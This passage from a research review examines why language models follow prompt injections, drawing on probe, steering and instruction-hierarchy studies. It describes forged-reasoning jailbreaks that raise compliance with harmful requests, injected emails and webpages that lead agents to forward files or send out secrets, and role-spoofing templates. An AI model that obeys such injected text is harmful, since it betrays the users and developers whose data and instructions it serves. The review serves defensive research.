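Researchers now have causal evidence about prompt injection too. Shilov and colleagues trained only a set of gates that scale each head's attention to trusted and untrusted text, and this stopped most of the attacks that had succeeded on Llama 3.3 70B in AgentDojo. The gates shifted most heads' attention away from untrusted text but shifted a minority's towards it. When the researchers kept only the gates on that minority in GPT-OSS 20B, the model flagged 28% of injected emails, up from 11%, so attention to an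 injection can help a model report the attack.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *IterInject* that blocking attention to injected text in mid-to-late layers of Qwen3.5-27B reversed about a third of successful attacks, while exchanging hidden states at the last token reversed few. Because blocking is an intervention, the result supports a causal role for attention in those attacks, but it is less clear what that role is. The agent has to read the attacker's address from the email to forward the contract files, and blocking attention could prevent it from reading the address even if it had already "chosen" to forward them.

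### An earlier stage or a rival explanation

Task competition and captured attention are easier to reconcile than they first appear, because attention heads build the task state. Function vectors, including those that Davidson and colleagues built from instructions, are sums of head outputs, and *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) defines the relevant heads as those that "encode and transport" them. If one of these heads attends to both the request and the hidden line, its output is roughly

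*o* = λ*o*ₜ + (1 − λ)*o*ᵢ,

where *o*ₜ and *o*ᵢ are what it would write after reading only the trusted or only the injected instruction, and λ is the request's share of the attention. This is the same form as the blend of task vectors that Xiong and colleagues patched into a model. The competition for attention sets the proportions of the blend, and the later layers act on the result.

In the softmax example, raising the hidden line's scores from 2 to 3 lowered λ from 0.5 to 0.27. In the earlier hypothetical model, where the log-odds of the trusted answer were 8(2λ − 1), that drop would cut the trusted answer's probability from 50% to about 2%. By changing the task state, a modest gain in attention could therefore make a breach nearly certain. This would be dilution, because the trusted state is weaker from the moment it forms.

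The task state can also influence attention. A head computes its query from the residual stream, so a state for "forward the files" that forms in one layer can make heads in later layers attend to the email and retrieve the address. The shift of attention would then be partly a result of the competition. Because a model has dozens of layers, attention and task state could reinforce each other several times before the agent acts.

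Captured attention remains a competing explanation if attention heads can produce the injected action without going through a task state. Induction heads could plausibly do this, because they copy text directly. To test this, a researcher could leave the shifted attention alone and add a vector that strengthens the "summarise" state in the layers just above it. If the agent goes back to summarising, the attention acted through something the task state can override. If it still forwards the files, even though the vector works on ordinary prompts, the heads probably have another path to the output.

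The small effect of exchanging hidden states at the last token doesn't necessarily favour that other path. The email is still in the context after the exchange, so heads in later layers can attend to it again and rebuild the injected state. Yu and colleagues' exchange, described earlier, changed the outcome much more often.

Nearly identical hidden states in successful and failed attacks would not support the rival account either. Most of each state encodes what the two have in common, such as the conversation, the tools and the language. Suppose this shared part has length 10, and the component along one perpendicular direction is +1 when the agent is about to forward the files and −1 when it is about to summarise. The cosine similarity of the two states is (100 − 1)/(100 + 1), or 0.98, even though the part that determines the action is exactly reversed. Averaging over many attacks can make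 the states look even more alike, because differences that vary from one email to the next cancel out.

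## Whether models mistake injected text for a trusted speaker

Premise 4 is that a model represents the source of text too weakly to favour the trusted task reliably. On the stronger misperceived-speaker account, a hidden line that sounds like the user acquires the user's authority. Ye and colleagues (ICML 2026) call this *role confusion*. They developed a way to measure it and argue that it causes prompt injection. Other researchers have since reproduced some of the main measurements, but the causal claim is still disputed.

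### Training a probe on the tags alone

A *role probe* is a linear probe that estimates which role a model assigns to each token. Ordinary conversations make poor training data for it because role tags (the markers around each stretch of text) are correlated with writing style. Text in user tags contains many questions and requests, so a probe could score well by recognising questions without learning anything about tags.

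Ye and colleagues broke this link with 250 passages of web text that belonged to no conversation. They wrapped each passage in the tags for system, user, model reasoning, assistant and tool in turn, which gave five copies with identical words. Only the tags' effect on the activations could distinguish the copies. They recorded the residual stream *h* at each token of the passage, leaving out the tags themselves, and trained a logistic regression at each layer:

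*P*(*r* | *h*) = exp(*w*ᵣ·*h* + *b*ᵣ) / Σ_q exp(*w*_q·*h* + *b*_q),

where *r* is one of the roles and the sum runs over all of them. The probability of the user role is the token's *Userness*. *Toolness* is the same for the tool role, and *CoTness*, from "chain of thought", for the model's own reasoning.

The researchers accepted a probe only if it also recognised roles in real conversations, which it had not been trained on. In a chat about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, the model's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness and the user's messages averaged 74% Userness. After the researchers deleted every tag, the reasoning still averaged 83% CoTness, whereas a probe that had learned only the effect of tags should have failed. When they wrapped the whole chat in user tags, the reasoning averaged 85% CoTness and only 2% Userness.

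The experiment closest to prompt injection put real users' messages inside tool tags. Across 200 conversations and four models, the messages still read as 76% to 88% user.

| Model | Userness in user tags | Userness in tool tags | Toolness in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3 | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

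Position can also override a tag, and for the system role it matters more than style. In gpt-oss-20b, untagged text at the start of the context read as almost entirely system text, while a correctly tagged system prompt inserted 100 tokens later read as about 5% system text on average.

### What a high Userness score leaves open

These results support premise 4, since the tool tag lowered Userness by only 3 to 12 points. Ye and colleagues conclude more strongly that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space", meaning in the model's activations. The probe can't establish that, because it could still respond to style later even though training on identical text kept it from learning from style.

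A toy example shows the difference. Suppose the model has two features. Feature *a* responds only to tags and equals +1 in user tags and −1 in tool tags. Feature *b* responds to tags in the same way but also rises when text sounds like a user. On neutral web text the two are always equal, so the probe has no reason to prefer one, and ordinary regularisation would split the weight between them. Let its score be *a* + *b*, with a positive score meaning "user". Now put a user's message in tool tags, and let its style add 4 to *b*:

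*a* = −1, *b* = −1 + 4 = 3, score = 2.

The probe classifies the message as user text, although *a* still identifies the tag correctly. A second probe, trained on text whose style and tags often disagree, would learn to rely on *a*. If such a probe could read the true tag from a real model, the model would contain the information it needs but not use it. Users would still be unprotected, but developers would have a different fault to fix.

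The measurements show that tags and style both shift the activations in the same direction, and that style shifts them further. They don't establish whether the model uses that direction to decide what to obey, which is a causal question.

### Forged reasoning

Ye and colleagues first studied this question with an attack that imitates the text a model trusts most in its context, its own reasoning. A reasoning model normally acts on its earlier conclusions without rechecking them. The attacker adds a passage written like the model's private reasoning, ending with the conclusion that the request is allowed. The passage arrives in a user message or a tool's output, so the model should treat it as somebody else's claim.

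On a benchmark of 313 harmful requests, six OpenAI models complied with 0–4% of the plain requests. Adding forged reasoning raised the rate to 17–52% for the GPT-5 models and above 80% for the other three. The style of the forgery mattered much more than the quality of its argument. Absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked about as often as plausible ones (60% against 63%), but average success fell from 61% to 10% when another model reworded each forgery in ordinary language while keeping its argument.

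The probe readings changed in the same way. In gpt-oss-20b, forged reasoning averaged 79% CoTness, compared with 68% for the model's real reasoning. The reworded versions averaged 29% CoTness and 63% Userness, so the model mostly represented them correctly, as user text. The researchers pooled all 626 attempts, forged and reworded, and grouped them by CoTness. Attacks succeeded 9% of the time in the lowest group and 90% in the highest.

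That steep rise could come almost entirely from the difference between the two versions. If every original forgery had an 85% chance of success and every reworded one 10%, regardless of CoTness, success would still climb from about 10% to about 85%, because the low-CoTness groups would contain mostly reworded text and the high-CoTness groups mostly original forgeries. Showing that CoTness itself matters would require evidence that it predicts success among forgeries written in the same style.

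### One command in 212 settings

The second experiment is closer to the mailbox case. A gpt-oss-20b agent had to summarise a webpage containing a command to send out a file of secrets. Ye and colleagues kept the command the same and varied the text around it, using 212 templates. Some stated in plain words who was speaking, others imitated the message formats of other models, and 30 gave no sign of a role. The researchers measured Userness only on the command, so any change had to come from how the surrounding text affected the model's representation of the command.

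Attributing the injected command to a user raised its Userness. Templates that did this made up 24% of the total but filled all of the top 5% by Userness. Over 1,000 trials, the injection success rate rose almost steadily with Userness, from 2% in the lowest group to 70% in the highest. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) found a related pattern in two newer models, though they measured resemblance to system text rather than user text. Their role probe separated successful injections from harmless text better than it separated failed ones.

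This design is better controlled than the one with forged reasoning because it holds the command fixed. It also measures Userness before the model writes anything, so the attack's success can't have caused the measured value.

### The causal argument

The step from these trials to a cause depends on four premises.

1. Chance decides which template a trial gets, so templates don't differ systematically in the webpages they appear on.
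2. Templates change the role that the model assigns to the command.
3. Templates affect success *only* by changing that role.
4. Userness is at least a rough measure of the assigned role.

If all four hold, and templates that produce higher Userness also produce more breaches, then the assigned role causes breaches. Charles Ye, commenting online as charlescye, defended this argument by comparing it to instrumental variables, a method from economics for studying causes that researchers can't set directly. To find out whether a training course raises wages, an economist might send out invitations at random. An invitation changes who attends but presumably has no other effect on wages, so any later wage difference between invited and uninvited people must come from the course. In Ye's comparison, the template corresponds to the invitation and the assigned role to the course.

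The first premise follows from the random sampling, and the rankings by Userness support the second and fourth. The third is the weak point, as it usually is with this method. Ye argues that any hidden factor behind both Userness and success would have to vary with the real tags when the words stay the same (because the probe learned to detect that), respond to false declarations of role, and influence whether the model complies. Ye contends that any realistic factor with all three properties is either the role itself or part of it.

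However, one template can have two separate effects. Imitating a message format might raise Userness and, independently, set the command apart from the surrounding text, so that the model treats it as a complete instruction rather than another sentence in the article. The first effect would have the first two of Ye's properties and the second effect would have the third, so no single factor would need all three. Ye could reply that standing apart as a complete message is part of having a role. That is reasonable, but it widens "role" to include anything about a tag that makes a model act, which makes the causal claim less informative.

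### Testing whether declarations act only through perceived role

An analysis in the appendix of Ye and colleagues' paper bears directly on the third premise. They predicted success from Userness and the declared role together, with templates that declared an assistant as the baseline:

log-odds of success = −2.16 + 6.01 × Userness + 0.84 (if declared user) − 0.64 (if declared tool).

Userness remained a strong predictor, as the paper emphasises. But if declarations acted only through perceived role, and Userness measured perceived role perfectly, the last two terms should be close to zero. Both differ significantly from zero at the 5% level (*p* = 0.025 and 0.043).

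At a Userness of 30%, the formula gives a command declared as the user's a 62% chance of success, and one declared as a tool's a 27% chance. A template that declares the command as a tool's would need about 25 more percentage points of Userness to make up the difference.

The result doesn't refute the third premise, because Userness is an imperfect measure. It comes from a linear probe at one layer, averaged over the command's tokens. Even if perceived role were the only path, commands declared as the user's would probably have a somewhat higher true value than other commands with the same Userness reading, so the declaration would keep some predictive power. We would expect the same regression result from a second path or from a single path measured with noise. Distinguishing them requires changing the model's internal state without changing the text.

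### A replication without a verdict

Owain Mogford, a professional red-teamer who attacks systems to test them, repeated the experiment on a single consumer graphics card. He used gpt-oss-20b, 16 harmful questions, and forged reasoning in its original and reworded styles. The main effects were in the same direction as in the original paper. He then asked whether the probe measures something that affects the model's behavior or only something correlated with the real cause.

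He first steered the activations along the probe's reasoning direction, which changes the internal reading without changing the text, but the attack success rate stayed flat. Even after he raised the CoTness of reworded forgeries to about 93%, only 4 of 16 attacks worked, compared with 12 of 16 for forgeries in the original style at the same CoTness. This looked like strong evidence against role confusion.

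But a null result is informative only if the method can change the outcome at all, so Mogford ran a positive control. He built a direction from the difference between successful attacks and attacks the model had refused. Steering along it also had little effect. Pushing successful attacks towards refusal reduced them from 12 to 10, and pushing refused ones towards compliance changed the count from 4 to 3. He therefore withdrew his conclusion that CoTness plays no causal role.

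Activation patching had a stronger effect. When Mogford replaced the activations of the forged passage with those of its reworded version at three layers, successes fell from 12 to 4. But this time the specificity control failed, because a random change of the same size reduced success just as much. An enlarged swap of only the role component also reduced success no more than an equally large swap of random components, so any large disturbance seems to break the attack.

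Two of his other observations did not rely on an intervention. About 95% of the difference between the original and reworded activations lay outside the directions that the role probe uses, and CoTness stopped predicting success once style was fixed. He thinks both favour the thermometer interpretation. The first is weak as a general test of the theory, since two wordings of a paragraph differ in many ways unrelated to role. The second is more serious, because we would see the same result if the pooled curve came only from the difference between the two styles. In his reply, charlescye accepted that rewording changes many things at once and that this experiment is harder to defend than the one with fixed commands. He suggested that CoTness may vary too little within one style to predict anything.

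Ye also agreed that the probe's directions are "downstream measurements" of the model's role feature rather than the feature itself. He and his colleagues had promising steering results early on, but these proved fragile. If Ye is right about the probe, Mogford's null result doesn't refute the theory, but the theory also becomes harder to refute. If nobody knows which direction carries the assigned role, any failed intervention may have missed it.

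### Steering text towards "user" and "tool"

A later experiment on gpt-oss-20b returned to the fixed-command design and took its direction from a different source. The agent again summarised a webpage containing a command to send out secrets. In one version of the page a declaration attributed the command to a user, and in the other to a tool. The experimenters averaged the activations on the command's tokens at layer 11 for each version and subtracted one average from the other:

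*v* = mean(*h* | declared user) − mean(*h* | declared tool).

Adding multiples of *v* to runs with the tool declaration raised success from near 0 to nearly 80%. Subtracting *v* from runs with the user declaration lowered success to near 0. A role probe three layers later showed that Userness and Toolness had moved as intended. Each steering strength had 50 runs, plus 20 with a random vector as a control.

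This is much better evidence than a correlation, because the outcome changed in both directions while the text stayed the same. It also avoids the problem with Mogford's steering, because the method clearly can change behaviour. But *v* contains everything that distinguishes the two declarations on those tokens. If a user declaration both raises Userness and marks the command as a complete instruction, *v* includes both effects, and the third premise is still untested. Building the vector from neutral web text in real user and tool tags would allow a stricter test, because that text contains no command to mark.

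*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) comes close to this stricter test, and its results differ between models. In gpt-oss-20b, steering along the user-versus-tool axis of a role probe changed attack success by itself. Successful attacks also had higher Userness than blocked ones at all 12 layers he examined. In Qwen3-30B, Userness didn't predict success, and steering along the role axis with matched strength had no effect. Steering did have an effect along a different direction, derived from the contrast between injections the model followed and those it resisted.

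Ye and colleagues found that in four models, including Qwen3-30B, users' messages in tool tags still read as 76% user. Style can therefore dominate how a model reads a text's role without that reading determining what the model obeys. Almost all the causal evidence for role confusion comes from gpt-oss-20b, which also separates roles unusually well. Ye and colleagues write that every model they tested clearly separated user from assistant text, but fewer clearly separated reasoning.

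The two studies also disagree about the injected text. Russinovich found that in 96% of gpt-oss-20b samples, the injection read as more tool-like than the legitimate record beside it. Ye and colleagues had found an average of 51% Userness and 33% Toolness for commands in their webpage attacks. Differences in the attacks and surrounding documents may explain some of this disagreement. Even so, an injection can succeed without sounding more like the user than the surrounding text does.

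### Misperceiving a role or disobeying the hierarchy

When an agent forwards the contract files, it may have mistaken the hidden line for the user's words. It may also have correctly represented the line as part of an email and followed it anyway, failing to obey the instruction hierarchy. The agent's behavior is the same in both cases, but the fixes differ. Making the source of text clearer inside the model, as some newer architectures try to do, would help with the first problem but might do nothing for the second.

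A model that resists an injection may be telling roles apart, or it may only have memorised known triggers. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) asks which of these defences teach, and Ye and colleagues adopt the distinction and conclude that current models mostly memorise. They report that the newest closed models now resist most forged reasoning, apparently because the models have learned to distrust reasoning that doesn't sound like their own, which is still a judgement about style. Charles Ye suspects that heavy adversarial training makes models give less weight to roles in general. He considers this bad for safety because a model's stated reasoning would then be a poorer guide to its actions. If he is right, perceived role could predict breaches less well in newer models even though their perception of roles hasn't improved.

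Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) describe a behavioural test in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*. They compared how often a model carries out a harmful task when the user asks for it and when the same request arrives in a tool's output, disguised as a user message in wording and layout. A model that mistakes the disguised text for a user message should comply about equally often in both cases. These are their results for AgentDojo's office workspace.

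| Model | User asks | Injected text asks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 104% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96% |

Four of the six models complied with injected requests disguised as user messages almost as often as with requests from the actual user. One of them is Claude Opus 5, which blocked nearly all single attempts in the Gray Swan benchmark. The conditions favoured the attacker, who could insert any text into the tool's output unfiltered and unaltered. Similar average compliance rates don't prove that a model complied with the same requests in both cases. A task-by-task comparison would be more convincing, because a model that mistakes injected text for the user's should still refuse whatever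 it would refuse from the user.

Edelman and colleagues also asked models who had sent a given message. The models misidentified the sender when the content was misleading, even without a false layout, and when a misleading layout surrounded random text. Models differed in which cue they relied on more. These results support misperception as a general problem, but they show that the emphasis on style is too narrow, since a model trained to ignore a user's tone could still mistake other text for a user's message because of its formatting.

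An agent can be right to follow text that it recognises as tool output, for example when the user tells it to do whatever the supplier's email asks. Russinovich found that the internal signature of injection-following was weak or absent in such cases. Merely mentioning instructions in the prompt didn't weaken the signature, so it seems to depend on whether someone has granted authority to the text.

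### Admitting the injected task or replacing the competition

Role confusion could be the first stage of task competition. The more the model takes the hidden line to be the user's, the more strongly it would represent "forward the files" as a task, which would then compete with the user's original task. But the misperceived-speaker account also allows that the model treats the line as the user changing their mind, in which case there would be no competing tasks.

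The two versions make different predictions about the user's own request. Let *u* be how user-like the hidden line reads, from 0 to 1, and let *s*ᵢ and *s*ₜ be the strengths of the injected and trusted tasks when each comes from the real user. If role perception admits the injected task to a competition, then roughly

log-odds of a breach = *u* × *s*ᵢ − *s*ₜ.

With *u* = 0.5, *s*ᵢ = 6 and *s*ₜ = 3, the chance of a breach is 50%. Strengthening the user's request to *s*ₜ = 5 reduces it to 12%. If a breach depends on the model mistaking the speaker, rather than on competition between the two requests, the chance is about *u* × *c*, where *c* is how often the model would grant the same request from the user. With *c* = 0.9, the chance is 45%, regardless of how strong the user's original request was.

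The ratios near 100% fit the replacement version, because the user's existing task seems to have interfered little, if at all, with the injection. However, the agents could often do both tasks in sequence, so the tasks may not have conflicted. A better test, which none of these studies ran, would use tasks that exclude each other, such as archiving an email and deleting it, and vary the strength of the user's request while holding Userness constant.

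Some evidence also suggests that models don't separate speaker from task. Yu and colleagues placed the same command in a user message either as a request to carry out or as a note to summarise. A probe distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.92 in Qwen 2.5 7B, even when quotation marks suggested the wrong answer. Yu and colleagues call this distinction *source role*. But the two prompts also set different tasks, so the probe may have detected whether the model was asked to summarise the command or carry it out.

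They then took the direction separating the two cases and swapped only the component along it between a user's request for the weather and a user's request for a calculation. At layers 18 to 22, this switched the model's choice of tool in 82% to 98% of pairs, while swapping the rest of the state switched it in 4% to 7%. At layers 8 to 16, swapping the component never switched the choice. Both requests came from the user, so swapping a component that encoded only the speaker would have had no effect. In the later layers of this model, the direction must also carry information about which action to take.

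The same ambiguity may affect Userness. User tags normally surround requests, so part of what they add to neutral text could be an expectation that there is something to do. A hidden line with high Userness might then be one the model has already begun to represent as a task, and steering it towards "tool" would weaken that representation as well as the impression that the user is speaking. A researcher could separate the two by taking an injected statement of fact, such as "the supplier has moved office", and steering it towards "user". If the agent treats the statement as something the user told it but takes no new action, the direction represents the speaker. If the agent starts looking for something to do, the direction represents at least part of a task.

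## How models settle conflicts between system and user instructions

According to premise 5, the outcome of the competition between two task states decides whether an attack succeeds. This is hard to test on real injections, because an attacker's instruction is often disguised and may be compatible with the user's task. Open conflicts between a system prompt and a user message are easier to test. If the system prompt specifies English and the user asks for French, the model can't follow both, and a short program can check which one it followed.

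### The instruction hierarchy

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Instruction Hierarchy* that models are vulnerable to prompt injection because they often give a developer's instructions the same priority as text from untrusted sources. Their hierarchy ranks system messages first, then user messages, then third-party content such as tool outputs. A lower-ranked instruction is *aligned* if it fits the higher-ranked ones, as when a customer asks a car-sales bot to speak Spanish. It is *misaligned* if it contradicts them or is unrelated to them, as when the customer asks the bot to explain the Navier–Stokes equations. The model should follow aligned instructions and ignore or refuse misaligned ones.

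The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples of aligned and misaligned instructions. For aligned instructions, they split a request into parts, placed the parts at different levels, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For misaligned instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen them. They treated every instruction in web pages and other tool outputs as misaligned.

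Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, wrote the rule as a procedure. Start with the set *B*₀ of all possible responses and take the roles in order: system, developer, user, tool. If *C*ᵢ is the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of role *i*, then

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if any response is in both sets, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

When the system prompt demands English and the user demands French, no response satisfies both, so the user's demand drops out.

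### How often models break it

In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) combined 100 simple writing tasks with six pairs of opposing rules, such as writing at least 300 words versus fewer than 50. Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, followed a rule 75% to 91% of the time when it was given alone. When the system message contained one rule and the user message contained its opposite, the models followed the system message's rule only 10% to 46% of the time on average.

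The content of a rule often mattered more than its source. For example, all six models tended to follow a rule to write in lower case over one to write in capitals, whichever had priority. Social cues also had more effect than system and user roles. When GPT-4o mini followed exactly one of the two rules, it followed the system's rule 48% of the time. When both rules were in the user message and a majority of experts backed one, it followed the majority's rule 78% of the time.

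Newer models do much better. In *IH-BENCHMARK*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested 32 model configurations, which followed the system's rule in 84.6% of conflicts on average. GPT-5.4 reached 98.3%. But this reliability doesn't extend to prompts that assign many levels of priority. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 scored 39.4% on such prompts, and the best model scored 42.7%.

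### Separating the role from the rule

A model may follow the system's rule because of what the rule says rather than because the system gave it. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, controlled for this with 41 pairs of incompatible rules, covering language, format, tone and wording. They tested every pair in both arrangements, so that each rule came from the system in some trials and from the user in others. Each of the eight models followed the rules at least 94% of the time when there was no conflict. When the rules conflicted, the models followed the system's rule between 10% (Llama 3.1 8B) and 96% of the time.

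They also put both rules in a single user message, where neither has a higher rank. They call the difference between the two conditions the *System Authority Delta*:

delta = (share following the system's rule) − (share following the same rule when it comes first in one user message).

| Model | Delta | Regime |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.45 | Respects the hierarchy |
| gpt-oss-20b | +0.20 | Respects the hierarchy |
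| Gemma 4 E4B | +0.19 | Respects the hierarchy |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.02 | No effect |
| Gemma 4 E2B | −0.03 | No effect |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.15 | Anti-hierarchy |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.26 | Anti-hierarchy |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.29 | Anti-hierarchy |

Gemma 3 scores near zero, probably because it has no separate system role and its chat format merges the system text into the user's message.

The negative scores are harder to interpret because moving a rule to the system message also puts the two rules in separate messages. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) measured the effect of that split in 14 open models, using a user's instruction and a saved note, both given the user role. When both were in one message, the models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either. When they were in separate messages, that share fell by 20 to 61 percentage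 points. A drop from 80% to 50% would give a delta of −0.30 even if the model ignored roles.

The Llama models may therefore favour the more recent message rather than the user. Putting the two rules in two consecutive user messages would be a better control. A bias towards the more recent message would also make the positive deltas underestimates. However, gpt-oss-20b is the only model in both studies, so the size of the effect in Llama is unknown.

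### Reading the winner before the answer

Balp-Straffon and colleagues then trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether it would follow the system or the user. The probes used the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The best probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.97. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two outcomes, so guessing scores 0.5 even when one outcome is rare.

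The researchers point out that a high score is unsurprising, because a model that produces two different outcomes must encode the difference somewhere. They therefore trained a second classifier without the activations, using only which pair of rules was in conflict, which way round they were, and which of five phrasings each side used. It scored 0.80, which is 17 percentage points lower than the score with activations.

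Part of this gap may come from a weakness in the baseline, which adds separate contributions from the rule pair and its direction. For example, a model that always writes plain text instead of JSON, and bullets instead of numbered lists, follows the system instruction only when that instruction is for plain text or bullets. The outcome then depends on the combination of pair and direction. A classifier that only adds the two contributions can't learn this for every pair, even though the information is in the prompt. A baseline with one term for each combination would be a fairer comparison.

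The replications also support a narrower conclusion than their scores suggest. The best probe for Qwen 2.5 7B scored 0.951, but it used the last token of the model's answer, when the model had already written everything the probe had to predict. The best probe for gpt-oss-20b scored 0.930 using the first token of the answer. When the researchers trained a probe on one category of rules and tested it on another, accuracy averaged 0.50 for Qwen and 0.56 for gpt-oss. If these models had a general signal for "the system wins", the probes should have transferred better between categories.

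### Why accurate probes point in different directions

The researchers used three kinds of probe on Llama. If μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations when the system and the user win, the simplest direction is the difference in means:

θ = μ₊ − μ₋.

The second probe corrects for how much activations vary within each outcome, which the covariance matrix Σ describes:

θ = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋).

The third is a logistic regression. At their best layers, the three directions had accuracies of 0.81, 0.97 and 0.92. Yet the first two were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.02, and the second and third were only loosely related, with a similarity of 0.30.

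A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose two independent features differ between the outcomes. The first differs by 6 on average, with a standard deviation of 3 within each outcome. The second differs by only 1, but its standard deviation is 0.25. The difference in means is (6, 1), which points almost entirely along the first feature and classifies about 85% of cases correctly. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ divides each difference by its variance, which gives

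(6/9, 1/0.0625) = (0.67, 16).

This direction points almost entirely along the second feature and classifies about 99% of examples correctly. Its cosine similarity with the other direction is only 0.21. The correction gives more weight to features that vary little, because even a small difference in them is informative.

Steering works only if later layers respond to the feature it changes. Adding a vector of length 6 along the first direction raises the first feature by 5.9, but adding one of the same length along the more accurate direction raises it by only 0.25. The first direction is therefore the better one to add if later layers respond to the first feature, and the more accurate direction is better if they respond to the second. Researchers can't determine from probe accuracy which feature the later layers respond to.

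### Changing the winner

Balp-Straffon and colleagues ran this test on four of the conflicts: JSON against plain text, bullets against numbers, past against present tense, and opening with "Hello" against "Greetings". They added vectors at layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B and counted only coherent answers, because one setting had seemed to raise compliance, but 98% of its output was repetition.

Without steering, the model followed the system instruction in 13.2% of coherent answers. The direction corrected by Σ⁻¹, which had the best separation, raised this only to 15.6%. The most effective vector was the average of four logistic-regression directions, one trained on each conflict. It raised compliance to 53.0% at strength 7. At strength 5, it reached 39.5%, while the four directions added one at a time reached 11% to 26%.

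Averaging could help by cancelling what is specific to each conflict. Suppose each direction is the sum of a shared part of length 1 and a specific part of length 2, with all the parts at right angles. The shared part is then 1/√5, or 45%, of the length of a single direction. In the average of four directions, the specific parts combine to a length of only 1, so the shared part rises to 1/√2, or 71%, of the total length. When added at the same length, the average therefore contributes 58% more of the shared part than a single direction does. The researchers also trained a logistic regression on all four conflicts together. It pointed in nearly the same direction as the average but steered less well. They attribute this to the conflicts with the largest differences dominating the regression.

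The results for individual conflicts only partly support the claim that the vector makes the model follow the system instruction. With the averaged vector, compliance was 85% when the system instruction required plain text and 95% when it required the present tense, but stayed at the floor when it required JSON or the past tense. In these two conflicts, the vector seems to push the model toward plain text and the present tense, whichever instruction requires them. The scoring program also counted some future-tense answers as present. The other two conflicts are better evidence for the claim, because compliance exceeded 65% whichever rule the system instruction contained, and a preference for one kind of output can't explain that.

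### Steering that ignores who is asking

*Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) had already found that a vector favoured one kind of output regardless of role. Its experiments used the same Llama model and about 120,000 prompts with conflicting rules. Some conflicts were between system and user, and others between social sources within a single user message, such as a chief executive and an intern. Probes could decode the outcome from early layers, with accuracy levelling off around layer 10. The direction for system–user conflicts was nearly unrelated to those for social conflicts.

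Zeng also estimated how much each rule's words raised or lowered the score of the first output token through the attention heads. In system–user conflicts, the two rules had opposite effects in 26% of cases, and the system's rule came out ahead in only 11% of these. In majority–minority conflicts, the majority's rule came out ahead in 72% of such cases. However, the calculation divides each rule's contribution by the sum of the two, which can be negative, so the rule with the effect larger in magnitude comes out ahead even if it lowered the score of the token the model chose.

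To make a steering vector, she subtracted the average state for system–user conflicts from the average state for majority–minority conflicts, hoping to give the system prompt some of the majority's influence. In one test, the system prompt required at least ten uses of the word "like" and the user prompt required fewer than two. With strong steering, the model used it 20 times, following the system prompt. When the two instructions were swapped, the same vector produced 339 uses, far over the system prompt's limit. The vector strengthened one kind of output rather than the influence of the system prompt.

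These are a few case studies, and in one of them a random vector of the same length also shortened the answers. The tested vector comes from comparing two kinds of prompt rather than two outcomes, so it may contain a good deal that is unrelated to which instruction the model follows. The reversed-role test is still useful, because a vector that controls the conflict has to favour opposite outputs when the system and user prompts swap rules.

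### Heads that react to a conflict

Wan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnose, Localize, Align*, looked for attention heads that settle conflicts. They wrote pairs of prompts in which the user's message either agreed with or contradicted the system's rule, and scored each head by how much its attention changed in amount, direction and distribution. The highest-scoring heads clustered around layers 18 to 22 of Llama 3.1 8B and around layers 19 to 23 of Qwen 2.5 7B.

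A change in attention doesn't show that a head settles the conflict, because the two prompts contain different words and attention would differ anyway. Heads at layers 18 to 22 may be carrying out a choice that earlier layers have largely made, since Zeng could read the outcome in the same Llama model by about layer 10, and Balp-Straffon and colleagues changed it at layer 12.

The researchers then fine-tuned only the layers containing these heads, using small trainable additions to the attention weights that affected every head in those layers, not just the sensitive ones. They tested the result on teams of language-model agents answering exam questions. In one framework, the Llama agents' accuracy on a set of hard science questions rose from 7.8% to 12.1%, but training randomly chosen layers raised it almost as much, to 11.7%. The choice of layers mattered more for how well agents kept to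 their assigned roles, which another model rated out of 5. That score rose from 1.8 to 2.7 with the selected layers and to 2.2 with random ones. This suggests the selected layers are a good place to train role adherence, but neither measure tests resistance to injections.

### A correct decision that changes nothing

A model can state the right decision in its reasoning and then violate it. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, read the reasoning of three models to find where each failure began. A model might overlook the higher-ranked instruction, rank the two wrongly, or rank them correctly and still give the wrong answer. In one case of the last type, the system prompt forbade revealing an access code, and the user asked for pseudocode describing the system's instructions. The model noted in its reasoning that the answer must not contain the code, then included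 the code in the pseudocode. This was the main type of failure for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the safety tests.

A probe that detected "the system's rule has priority" would have described that reasoning correctly but mispredicted the answer. Balp-Straffon's probes avoid this problem because they were trained on what the model did, but predicting the model's actions is different from controlling them.

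A direction that predicts the winner is also not enough to establish Premise 5, which is that the relative strength of *two* task states decides the outcome. These probes give a single score, which could measure the difference between two strengths but could equally measure a plan for the answer that the model formed without ever representing both tasks.

### From a formatting rule to a hidden line

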